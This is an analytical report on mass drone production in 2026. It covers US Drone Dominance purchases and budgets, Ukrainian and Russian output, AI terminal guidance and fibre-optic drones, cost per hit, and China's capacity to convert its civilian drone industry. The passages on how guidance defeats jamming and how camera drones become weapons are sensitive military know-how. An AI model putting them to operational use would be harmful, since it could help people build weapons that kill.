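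Purchases so far fit the lower target better. After the second competition, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, Harper reported. Added to the 30,000 from the first round, that would bring the total to about 90,000. The last two rounds would have to add 110,000 to reach 200,000, or 250,000 to reach the original figure.

Deliveries are well behind orders. In March, Travis Metz, the program's manager, told senators that military units would receive the first 30,000 drones over the next five months. By mid-June, the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). In late August, when the five months were up, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that parts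 shortages were slowing the companies' deliveries. The Pentagon had, understandably, made the problem worse by planning to exclude motors and batteries from China and some other countries starting with the second round.

Even a full stockpile would become less useful over time. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had recently visited Odesa, told the hearing that Ukrainians were changing their drones every two weeks, while the American competitions came every six months. A rival assessing a stockpile of 200,000 American drones in 2028 should therefore consider how many could still get past that year's jammers.

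### A permanent command and a much larger budget

On September 30, 2026, the administration proposed to make all this permanent when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command would both buy and operate drones, so that troops and engineers could change designs together. Hegseth hopes to establish it by October 1, 2027, under a four-star officer, but needs legislation from Congress. West and a Navy SEAL, Max Strasiser, are leading the preparations, which Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger force of armored French knights.

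The money under discussion has grown even faster. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026, includes $53.6 billion under the Drone Dominance name, more than 50 times the cost of Replicator. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown:

| Part of the fiscal 2027 request | Billions of dollars | Share |
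|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defenses against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and systems for drones that work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

"Drone Dominance" refers to both a $1 billion purchase of FPV drones and a much broader request about 50 times as large.

On October 14, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion more in a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. He spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", and of millions in later years. The first figure roughly matches the earlier plan if "this year" meant fiscal 2027, but is far more than the Pentagon had reported delivering if it meant 2026. Oliverio treats the $50 billion as separate from the regular request but notes that it is unclear from the budget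 documents whether the two overlap, or whether all of the $50 billion would buy drones, so it would be a mistake to add the two sums and get more than $100 billion for drones.

The sums also don't show the most important facts: how many drones the Pentagon will buy and what kind. If it spent the whole $16.9 billion on $5,000 drones, it could buy nearly 3.4 million. At $50,000 each, a plausible price for a long-range drone, it could buy about 340,000, which would be more alarming despite the smaller number. In practice, the money will also pay for much more expensive aircraft and vessels, so it will buy fewer drones in either case.

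### Requested, appropriated, ordered and delivered

Before anyone can use an American weapon, the Pentagon requests money, Congress appropriates it, the Pentagon places an order and a factory delivers. Press reports often mix these stages, though the amounts at each stage can differ greatly. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on ten awards for which the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, only $50 million. That was less than 1% of the awards' value, and the rest depended on Congress.

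| Program | Planned or requested | Appropriated | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025, for about $1 billion | More than $200 million acknowledged for 2024, and $500 million for similar drones in the 2025 budget law | Thousands on contract by June 2025 | Hundreds by June 2025 |
| Drone Dominance FPV purchases | 340,000, later "over 200,000" | Just over $1 billion | 30,000 in the first round, with about 60,000 planned for the second | A first batch and nearly 2,000 more by June 2026 |
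| Counter-drone awards of September 2026 | More than $5 billion | Mostly awaiting Congress | $50 million obligated | None reported with the awards |
| Fiscal 2027 plans | $53.6 billion, and a reconciliation request of about $50 billion | Not part of the request | Not part of the request | Not part of the request |

Each step to the right gives a rival better evidence. A request may be an opening bid in a negotiation with Congress, and the Pentagon has reason to make it sound urgent, while a delivered drone can be used. But a rival that waits for deliveries may wait too long, since factories built for one order can fill the next one faster. American officials say openly that the purchases are meant to build this capacity. In their testimony, West and Metz listed strengthening the country's drone manufacturers first when they described Hegseth's plan.

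### What reached the Middle East

The Pentagon's largest announced delivery went to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The command received more than 25,000 systems in 2026, the year the United States fought Iran, at a cost of about $782 million, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in Seapower Magazine as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

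More than 24,000 of the systems, about 94% of the total, were for defense against drones, although the headline suggests an enormous force of attack drones. About 1,300 (about 5%) were one-way attack drones, and just over 100 were unmanned surface and underwater vessels. The release doesn't break down the cost by type, but if the attack drones cost $50,000 each, they would account for $65 million, or about 8% of the total cost.

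These shares depend on what the Pentagon counts as a system. Merops, a counter-drone weapon, launches small interceptor drones. A defense official told Janes that the United States had deployed more than 20 Merops systems in the region. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 of the interceptors within about eight days of the war's start. The Pentagon hasn't said that it counted each interceptor as a system, but if it did, they could be more than half of the 24,000. In that case, much of the delivery was ammunition that the troops would use up.

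"Counter-drone" can also include strike drones. The Pentagon's counter-drone contract with Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy, covers the Hornet strike drone as well as Merops interceptors and a quadcopter. The War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract* confirms that American forces were using all three in the Middle East. The grouping may be reasonable, since destroying drones before their crews launch them is one way to stop them. Still, some of the 24,000 systems could be Hornets, and a rival cannot tell how many from the published count.

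The main finding would still hold unless thousands of strike drones were misclassified. The Pentagon's biggest reported delivery consisted mostly of defenses and went to a region where American troops were under drone attack. That is strong evidence of ordinary military need. It is weaker evidence of how the United States would equip its forces against China or Russia, which is what those governments care about.

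### How a rival might read the program

Of everything in the program, the FPV purchases should worry a distant rival least. The drones are short-range weapons, the United States was plainly late in buying them, and officials explain the purchases by pointing to Ukraine. If the program included nothing else, a rival would have good reason to see it as an overdue effort to catch up.

Whether drones replace other weapons or add to them is more informative. In 2023, Hicks promised that Replicator would not take money from long-range missiles and called the drones a complement to them. By 2026 the Pentagon was considering a trade. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if the reconciliation money did not arrive, officials would ask how many of the military's most sophisticated and expensive weapons they were willing to "sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon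 may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). A rival would have more reason to see the drones as ordinary modernization if the Pentagon gave up missiles to pay for them than if it bought both, so the extra $50 billion would be more alarming than the drones themselves.

Autonomy is harder to judge. West told senators that he wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third competition, and Metz said the second would favor drones that do not need constant piloting. That could mean little more than terminal guidance. But Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the committee, worried that large numbers of autonomous systems would make miscalculation more likely, and asked what the Pentagon was doing about it. Given 28 seconds to answer, Metz said the topic needed 28 hours, then said that human operators were "on the loop" all the time, meaning that they supervise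 the drones and can intervene. He did not explain how they would intervene once jamming had cut the link. A foreign government would learn little from the exchange about what the drones may do on their own.

The drone purchasing program is called Drone Dominance, and West has promised "decisive, affordable mass". When Hegseth announced the new command and a project on future warfare, he spoke of achieving "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come". Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to sabotage a bid for dominance. A suspicious reader could find that the drone and AI programs are described in nearly the same words.

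The title of a program that buys FPV drones need not imply a plan to neutralize nuclear weapons. American officials use words like "dominance" to win money from Congress and to please a president who likes them; the same administration has a council for "energy dominance". But Hicks and her advisers chose their words in 2023 partly for a PLA audience, so Chinese analysts have some reason to assume that later officials did too.

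The Pentagon has said how many long-range one-way drones it sent to the Middle East. It has also said it is expanding deliveries to the Pacific and Europe, but Seapower Magazine's reprint of the announcement doesn't give a number for either region, the figure that would help a rival most.

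## Ukraine's drone industry and what mass production has changed in the war

If President Volodymyr Zelensky's figures are right, Ukraine built more drones every two weeks in 2026, on average, than the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program plans to buy by 2028. Russia builds drones on a similar scale, so the war is the best available evidence of what happens when both sides mass-produce cheap drones.

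### Counting Ukraine's drones

For the first two years of the full-scale war, sales are a better guide to Ukraine's drone industry than drone counts. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the industry sold drones worth 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion (about $1 billion) in 2024. These figures probably leave out many sales, since the government's drone contracts for 2024 alone came to 114 billion hryvnias.

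Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2024 range from 1.5 million, in StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), to OSW's 2.2 million. For 2025, OSW expected more than 4.5 million, and StrategyPage later gave about 5 million. In June 2026, Zelensky said that Ukraine would build about 10 million drones that year and could double that number (Костенко 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later, 20 million had become a target that depended on foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 20 million figure refers to capacity rather than output.

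The latest estimate, from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, is 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026, excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reported it in late November. The estimate fits Zelensky's total fairly well, though both men may have used the same official numbers.

Ukraine's state procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence notice *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) gives the sum in dollars. The government's 2024 contracts covered 1.6 million drones at an average price of about 71,000 hryvnias, or $1,700. At that price,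 the contracts from the first half of 2026 would cover 4.7 million drones, so an annual output of 10 million is at least plausible.

Deliveries lag behind orders, as they do in the United States. By October 2026, the agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 but received only about 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported these figures, but its headline refers to production when the ministry was describing deliveries to the army. The headline also gives the increase as 370%, but 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%.

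| Year | Built | Ordered by the state | Delivered to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sales of 14.1 billion hryvnias | – | – |
| 2023 | Sales of 23.6 billion hryvnias | – | – |
| 2024 | 1.5 to 2.2 million | 1.6 million | – |
| 2025 | 4.5 to 5 million | – | – |
| 2026 | About 10 million expected, with capacity for perhaps 20 million | By October, 5.5 times the 2025 number | By October, almost 3.7 times the 2025 number |

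### Workshops, points and fast redesign

Much of this industry did not exist before the invasion. OSW counted 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025, nearly all of them drone makers. At first the army didn't pay for enough drones, so volunteers raised money from the public and assembled drones in makeshift home workshops. Such workshops are hard for Russia to bomb and can build what a particular unit wants. But the quality varies, and the Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch Ukraine created for drones in 2024, ended up operating more than 250 models.

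The government first tried to impose order in December 2024 by requiring a certificate for each model, but this slowed purchases and, according to OSW, gave officials new opportunities for corruption. In June 2025 it took the opposite approach with DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where brigades choose their own drones and the state pays. In-stock drones now reach units in nine days on average. Since March 2026 the ministry has ranked models by their combat results to guide its direct purchases. The General Staff uses this ranking and units' requests to draw up the list of drones to buy.

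Rozouvan (2026) explained in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* that units also earn "e-points" for successful strikes and can spend them on equipment. A maker therefore loses customers quickly if its drone stops working against current jammers. Redesign is easy because most of the drones are variations on one cheap frame. CSIS, a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of soldiers, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that a unit can swap parts to turn the same quadcopter into a one-way attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay. The industry still depends on imported motors, batteries and electronics, mostly from China.

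Ukraine's drone industry is hard for outsiders to assess. Of the 114 billion hryvnias in government drone contracts for 2024, only 15.4 billion went through public tenders. The rest was secret, as is normal in wartime.

### Russia's output

Almost all detailed figures for Russian production come from Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine quotes two of them. The Ukrainian General Staff said that Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. Bloomberg, citing Ukrainian intelligence, put the plan at 7.3 million, with 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. Russia's plan would be slightly below Firsov's estimate for Ukraine, but the difference is well within the likely error.

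In July 2026, Russian Deputy Defense Minister Alexei Krivoruchko also reported an increase, saying that the number of drones delivered to the troops had more than doubled compared with 2025 "to ensure superiority over the enemy" (Sputnik, *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026). Sputnik is state media, and Krivoruchko did not say how many drones were delivered. Both sides have a reason to make Russian output sound large, since Ukraine wants more aid and Russia wants to discourage Ukraine.

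Russia also builds many more drones for distant targets than it did early in the war. Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia had ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026 to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses. FPV production is in the millions, so that number can only refer to larger drones, and it would allow Russia to launch more than 270 a day. Zelensky says internal Russian documents allocate $12 billion for 2027 to jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which can circle an area before they attack (Fratsyvir (2026), *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

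### How terminal guidance works

An ordinary FPV drone is most likely to fail just before it reaches its target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the video as the drone gets close. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. CSIS also reports a delay of two or three seconds in the video link, which makes a fast-moving vehicle very hard to hit under manual control.

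Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area as usual, finds a target on the screen, places a marker on it and flips a switch. In the system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, a red square closed around a moving truck and the onboard computer took control.

One algorithm then finds the truck again in each new frame of video, and another turns the truck's position on the screen into steering commands. If the truck moves left in the picture, the drone turns left. A small neural network, trained on images of vehicles, keeps redrawing the truck's outline so that the tracker doesn't start following a bush instead. None of this needs a radio link, so if the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's radius, the drone flies through the jamming to the target.

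NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the same company's drone against a car that an employee drove along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash showing that the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The computer can fly the last 500 metres. At 100 km/h, that takes about 18 seconds, during which a pilot whose signal was jammed could not call off the attack.

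The technology usually hits a tank somewhere, but it can't yet be relied on to hit a weak spot and destroy the tank. One soldier, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it worked poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground, and called it "still raw, unfinished tech". The pilot must also first get the drone within sight of the target. Another common Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, helps with that by holding the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area.

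### How much autonomy is in use

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones that CSIS counted for that year. The share has grown a great deal since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the widespread use of AI on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range "middle-strike" drones to 2026. NPR reports that dozens of units use The Fourth Law's drone. The company's module costs $50 to $100, so price is hardly an obstacle. Neither account gives a percentage, so "widespread" could mean a tenth of all FPV drones or half.

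Fibre-optic drones are a competing answer to jamming. Each trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and a clear picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had such drones in 2023 but dropped them in favor of AI. Russia fielded them in summer 2024 and deployed them in large numbers from early 2025. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's choice had turned out far more effective. Ukraine has since changed course, and by September 2026 fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones its National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych (2026), *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*).

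In Ukraine's National Guard, at least, human pilots now control most drones over a wire until impact. An analyst who assumed that a rival's production of millions of drones meant millions of new autonomous weapons would greatly overestimate how many it had.

Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield and reported that people still decided whether to attack. Even the December 2024 assault near Lyptsi, in which Ukraine sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry, relied on remote operators. The Fourth Law's staff told NPR that a human always selects the target, though its founder also said that such software can choose one. The Hornet is harder to classify. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the drone's optical system as capable of "autonomous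 detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which could mean that it attacks without human approval or that it proposes a target and waits for approval. Russia's V2U may also belong in this category. It has partly autonomous navigation and a reported range of 100 kilometres, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Both armies now have large numbers of drones, but CSIS found only small experiments with swarms. Ukraine has since signed an agreement to share battlefield data with British companies that want to develop swarms.

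### What a hit costs

Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that very good pilots manage 30 to 50%. The CSIS study puts the success rate with terminal guidance at 70 to 80%, and the number of drones needed for each target falls from eight or nine to one or two.

Converting this into money requires a price per drone. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) places the Vyriy 15, which has terminal guidance and reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away, in the $500 class. That is probably low for an average drone. RBC-Ukraine describes the $50 to $100 guidance module as less than 10% of the price of a typical FPV drone, which would make the typical price more than $500 and possibly more than $1,000. The table uses $500 and adds $100 for guidance.

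| Reported result | Drones per success | Price per drone | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, without guidance | 8–9 | $500 | $4,000–4,500 |
| CSIS, with guidance | 1–2 | $600 | $600–1,200 |
| Magyar's Birds, a Ukrainian drone unit, March 2025 | 2.2 | $500 | $1,100 |
| OSW, targets destroyed | 2.5–5 | $500 | $1,250–2,500 |
| CSIS, with guidance, at the Pentagon's price | 1–2 | $5,000 | $5,000–10,000 |

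In one month, Magyar's Birds flew more than 11,600 sorties and hit over 5,300 targets, according to the unit's own data, quoted by Asia Times. OSW relies on an estimate that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets.

All of these costs are small compared with the price of a tank. Even at the highest Ukrainian figure, the price of a $2 million vehicle would pay for more than 400 hits. A $10,000 supply van is still a good target for a $500 drone, but a hit that took two $5,000 American drones would cost as much as the van. Comparing prices is little help to a commander when the target is two or three men on foot.

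There are good reasons to suspect that the real costs are higher. Manufacturers that were selling terminal guidance supplied much of the evidence for it. The improvement wasn't measured in a controlled trial, so the guided drones may have gone to better pilots or easier targets. In its own summary, CSIS says that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% would make it 3.5 to 8 times as likely. The 70–80% figure may also leave out drones lost before the pilot could lock on. If jamming brought down half of all drones on the way, even perfect guidance would raise the overall success rate only to 50%. OSW cites an estimate that jammers neutralized up to 75% of both sides' drones in 2024.

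Units have an incentive to overcount hits, because reported hits earn e-points that they can exchange for new equipment. Few brigades could match the numbers of Magyar's Birds, which was one of the five units Ukraine considered its most effective. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, became head of the Unmanned Systems Forces in July 2025. The calculation also omits the scouts that find the target, the pilots' training and the drones that crash on the way to the front.

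Even if the true cost is several times higher, an FPV drone remains a cheap way to destroy a vehicle. That much seems safe.

### Revolution or attrition

In the spring of 2022, as the full-scale war began, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They examined recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three popular beliefs about drones: that they slip past air defenses and so favor the attacker, that they let weak states fight strong ones on equal terms, and that they make close combat unnecessary. In their account, air warfare has been a contest between hiders and finders since at least the 1960s, and aircraft that expose themselves, including drones, get shot down. To survive, drones need skilled crews and expensive support, which weak states usually lack.

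The war in Ukraine soon tested the argument, which Calcara and colleagues repeated in July 2022 in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*. They were right about the drones they had studied, which cruise at medium altitude and weigh more than 600 kilograms. Ukraine lost almost all of its Turkish-made Bayraktars in the first months, according to Meduza (2025), because Russian air defenses were too dense. But their study did not cover the $500 quadcopters that people now mean when they talk about a revolution.

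Arguments that drones have revolutionized warfare usually start with casualties. OSW cites estimates that drones cause 70 to 80% of Russian dead and wounded. West and Metz told the Senate that small one-way drones account for most casualties in the war. The figures look similar for Ukrainian casualties, at least near Pokrovsk. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, quoted a Ukrainian specialist's data from one medical facility there, in which FPV drone attacks along the highways accounted for 70% of injuries.

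The share of casualties caused by drones is limited evidence of how much they have changed the war. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of shells, so the share would have risen even if drones had replaced artillery without killing more people. A weapon can also cause most of the casualties without producing a breakthrough, as artillery did for years on the Western Front in the First World War.

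Drones have changed the kind of war being fought since 2022 by widening the zone where movement is deadly, so that armies can't gather troops or drive trucks there in daylight. In early 2025, Ukraine set out to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, in which drones would attack anything that moved, and both armies have pulled tanks and guns back several kilometres from the front. According to Firsov, Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 men at the start of the war to two, three or four. Axe reports that since the spring of 2026, AI-guided middle-strike drones have been hitting supply convoys up to around 150 miles (240 kilometres) from the front.

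Yet the hider-finder theory explains much of this. Small drones have made finding so easy that even individual soldiers now have to hide. An attacker has to move, which makes him easy to find, while a defender can stay in a cellar, so drones have mostly favored defense on the ground. OSW reports that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to require dozens of soldiers. Close combat hasn't disappeared. Firsov points out that Russia can take territory only with infantry, so it keeps sending those groups of three.

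The belief that drones help weak states has held up better than Calcara and colleagues expected. Without drones, Ukraine would have had far less to counter Russia's artillery. But both sides can afford cheap drones, and each has copied what worked for the other. Russia's fibre-optic drones helped drive Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region in early 2025, and Ukraine delivered the first of its own to its army that April. Russian drones were attacking Ukrainian supply roads around Pokrovsk in the summer of 2025, before Ukraine's middle-strike campaign did the same to Russian supply roads on a larger scale.

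An advantage of that kind can win a region without ending a war. CSIS notes that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer. Software might therefore give one side a more lasting lead. Axe thinks that AI-guided middle-strike drones "may prove to be a decisive development". *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) shows the risk of dismissing drones too early. Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served on an FPV team, was disillusioned by how easily the drones were jammed, but according to Axe, terminal guidance had largely solved that problem within about a year. In November 2026, however, Firsov was still arguing that Ukraine could turn the war around if Europe tripled its support, which suggests that drones had not yet given Ukraine a decisive breakthrough.

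The article *The drone revolution?* criticizes the academic debate for splitting into enthusiasts and skeptics, with little room between them. A sensible middle position is that mass production has changed how soldiers move, hide, get supplies and die, but has so far not given either side a way to win. The Australian Army Research Centre sees the real shift in the ability to design, build and adapt drones quickly, and Ukraine and Russia have each been ahead in this at different times.

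The two kinds of drone war also fit different parts of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Along the front, defenders have enough drones to cover nearly every path an infantryman could take, and adding more drones on both sides seems to favor them. Over Ukrainian cities, Russia is betting that its 100,000 larger drones will exhaust the defenses. In the model, adding weapons on both sides still helps the attacker while defenses can be exhausted this way.

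### Could such an industry look like a bid for superiority?

Ukraine shows some signs of a bid for superiority. Its output has roughly doubled each year since 2024, and its military wants to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems wherever it can. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet drones at targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, or about 110 a day, according to a defense source quoted by Rozouvan. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, it used small drones against aircraft that belong to Russia's nuclear forces.

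Front-line demand explains most of the output. In 2025, OSW estimated that a brigade needed about 2,500 FPV drones a month and was getting several hundred. At that rate, a hundred brigades, to take a round number, would need 3 million a year. Firsov's figure of 8 to 9 million is well above that, but the OSW estimate dates from before drones had taken over so much of the fighting, and other units use them too. Most of these drones are short-range weapons that soldiers choose for their own stretch of front and use up soon after they arrive. Russia has a similar number of its own, so there is little need to explain Ukraine's output as a bid for superiority.

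The middle-strike drones are a better reason for concern. Axe puts their production at tens of thousands a year, compared with millions of FPV drones. While the war lasts, Russia can roughly check the middle-strike figure by counting the drones that arrive.

A ceasefire would remove this check. If the factories kept running at their 2026 rate, Ukraine would have 10 million unused drones after a year, about 50 times what the Pentagon has promised to buy by 2028. Ukraine would have good reason to keep them, because Russia might attack again. Ukraine and its European neighbors would face the same puzzle about a Russian industry able to build 100,000 larger drones a year, because nightly raids would no longer show where those drones were going.

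## China's drone factories and the Chinese military's purchases

Ukraine and Russia built their drone industries largely on Chinese parts. China has the world's biggest drone industry, most of it civilian, but does not publish how many attack drones its military buys. Foreign governments therefore tend to judge the Chinese military by what Chinese factories could build, which may be very different from what the military has.

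### The civilian industry

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, has roughly 70% of the world market for consumer and commercial drones. Chinese makers together have more than 80%, according to ThePrint's *Cheap, deadly, mass-produced* (2026). It also reports that China exported over 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, or about 400,000 a month, about 25% more than a year earlier. At that rate, China exports more drones in four days than the three leading American makers of small drones were together building in a year in mid-2025, which was about 48,000 according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London.

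At the same rate, exports would reach 4.8 million for the year, and sales inside China would probably bring total output above 5 million. That is only about half of what Ukraine expects to build in 2026. But counting only complete drones understates the size of China's industry, because Chinese factories also supply many of the motors and electronics for the roughly 17 million small drones that Ukraine and Russia planned for the year.

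China's hold on drone parts is even stronger than on finished drones. The battery figure in the table comes from The Next Web, and the magnet shares come from S&P Global, which cites the International Energy Agency. The rest comes from Tollast, whose price comparisons are approximate.

| Part | China's position | Doing without China |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | About 99% of the cells in consumer and commercial drones | Almost no other suppliers |
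| Magnets for motors | 94% of permanent magnets and 91% of rare-earth refining | Up to ten times the price |
| Flight controllers, the circuit boards that steer the drone | One company, SpeedyBee, long dominated sales to Ukraine | About $180 with a speed controller, compared with $70 |
| Cameras | Cheap cameras from Foxeer and others, and most germanium lenses for thermal cameras | Several times the price |

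None of these parts is especially hard to make one at a time, and a hobbyist can wind a motor by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American parts maker Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the difficulty is making 10,000 identical motors at a low price, which Chinese companies have spent 30 years learning to do.

### From camera drone to weapon

Ukrainian soldiers showed in 2022 that a civilian quadcopter needs few changes to become a weapon. They dropped grenades from DJI's Mavic drones using 3D-printed holders, and modified the software to stop AeroScope, a DJI receiver, from revealing the pilot's location. Their heavy bomber drones closely followed the design of crop sprayers. China has more than 300,000 farm drones in use, according to Global Times' *China's agricultural drone fleet exceeds 300,000 units, ranking first in the world* (2026).

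A drone factory that switched to making attack drones by the hundred thousand could keep using the same frames, motors and batteries. It would have to replace the ordinary radio with one that resists jamming, or with a fibre-optic cable, which Chinese companies already sell to both sides in Ukraine. It might also add terminal guidance. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai, that advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for 10-inch FPV drones. Another manufacturer would have to make the warhead and fuze, because an electronics plant is not suited to handling explosives. The army would also need pilots, spare batteries and units trained to use the drones together.

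How long this would take is uncertain. Ukraine needed about two years to go from makeshift workshops to around 2 million drones a year, while under attack and importing its parts. China already has the parts and the assembly lines, so it could plausibly do the same in less than a year. If it diverted a quarter of its current exports, for example, it would have 100,000 airframes a month, or a million in ten months.

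Magnets would not limit drone production. Each small drone motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, according to The Next Web, so a million quadcopters would need 20 to 60 tonnes. That is about the amount used in 70 to 200 wind turbines, at 300 kilograms each. Chips would be a limited problem. Many flight controllers use processors from STMicroelectronics, a European company, but the company has expanded production in China, and a Chinese competitor, ArteryTek, sells a comparable chip.

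Warheads and pilots look like tighter limits. Russia's reported plan for 2026 included 7.8 million drone warheads, and a country can't make those by converting a camera factory. A British Army officer told Tollast that FPV drones can have high accident and failure rates because flying them takes so much training.

Some local governments want to use car manufacturing to produce drones. Liangping, a district of Chongqing, is adapting the city's car and motorcycle supply chains to make them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026). The claim rests on an official's promise at an industrial forum, which is weak evidence of future output. Car plants are best at making one design in enormous numbers, but Ukrainian units change their drones every couple of weeks, so such a plant might suit a longer-range drone with a stable design better than an FPV drone.

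### The order for a million drones

The best-known figure for Chinese military purchases is an order for almost a million one-way attack drones, due by 2026. The figure comes from one conversation in December 2024, when a representative of Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, told the defense news site Defence Blog that the company had "an order for almost a million drones for our government" and was turning away other customers. The site's article, *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, did not name the representative or say what type of drone the government had ordered.

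Later accounts made the order seem more certain without adding evidence. Tollast repeated it, citing only Defence Blog, and described the drones as multirotors, which the original report did not. DroneXL (2025) mentioned the order in an article about a Bloomberg editorial that called on the United States to develop cheaper defenses against Chinese attack drones.

The order may be real, but the claim is too weak to use as a count of China's arsenal. China exports a million small drones about every eleven weeks, and at $500 each they would cost $500 million, which the PLA could easily afford. But a sales representative has an obvious reason to tell a journalist that demand is high. If the PLA had received a million FPV drones by now, it would also need many pilots and new units to fly them, and these would be hard to hide completely.

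### What the PLA has shown

The evidence for larger systems is better, partly because Chinese state media like to show them. A commentator quoted in Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026) estimated that the GJ-11 stealth drone has a takeoff weight of over 10 tons. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) reports on footage of three large reconnaissance drones that pass intelligence to the army, the navy and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

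China also has two kinds of drone carrier. The *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult for launching drones, began sea trials in November 2025. The Jiutian is itself a drone, built to release about 100 smaller ones in flight. Datenna (2025), a company that sells intelligence on Chinese technology, gives the Jiutian's expected range as 7,000 kilometres.

In March 2026, state television showed Atlas, a truck-based swarm system. One launcher holds 48 drones, and one command vehicle can coordinate 96. Engineers from its developer, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), say the drones can finish a mission together with no signal. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that a CETC research institute was more cautious that September, warning that hundreds of drones flying together can look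 impressive without being effective in combat. The institute described China as moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations toward systematic deployment, which suggests that the PLA does not yet have swarms in large numbers.

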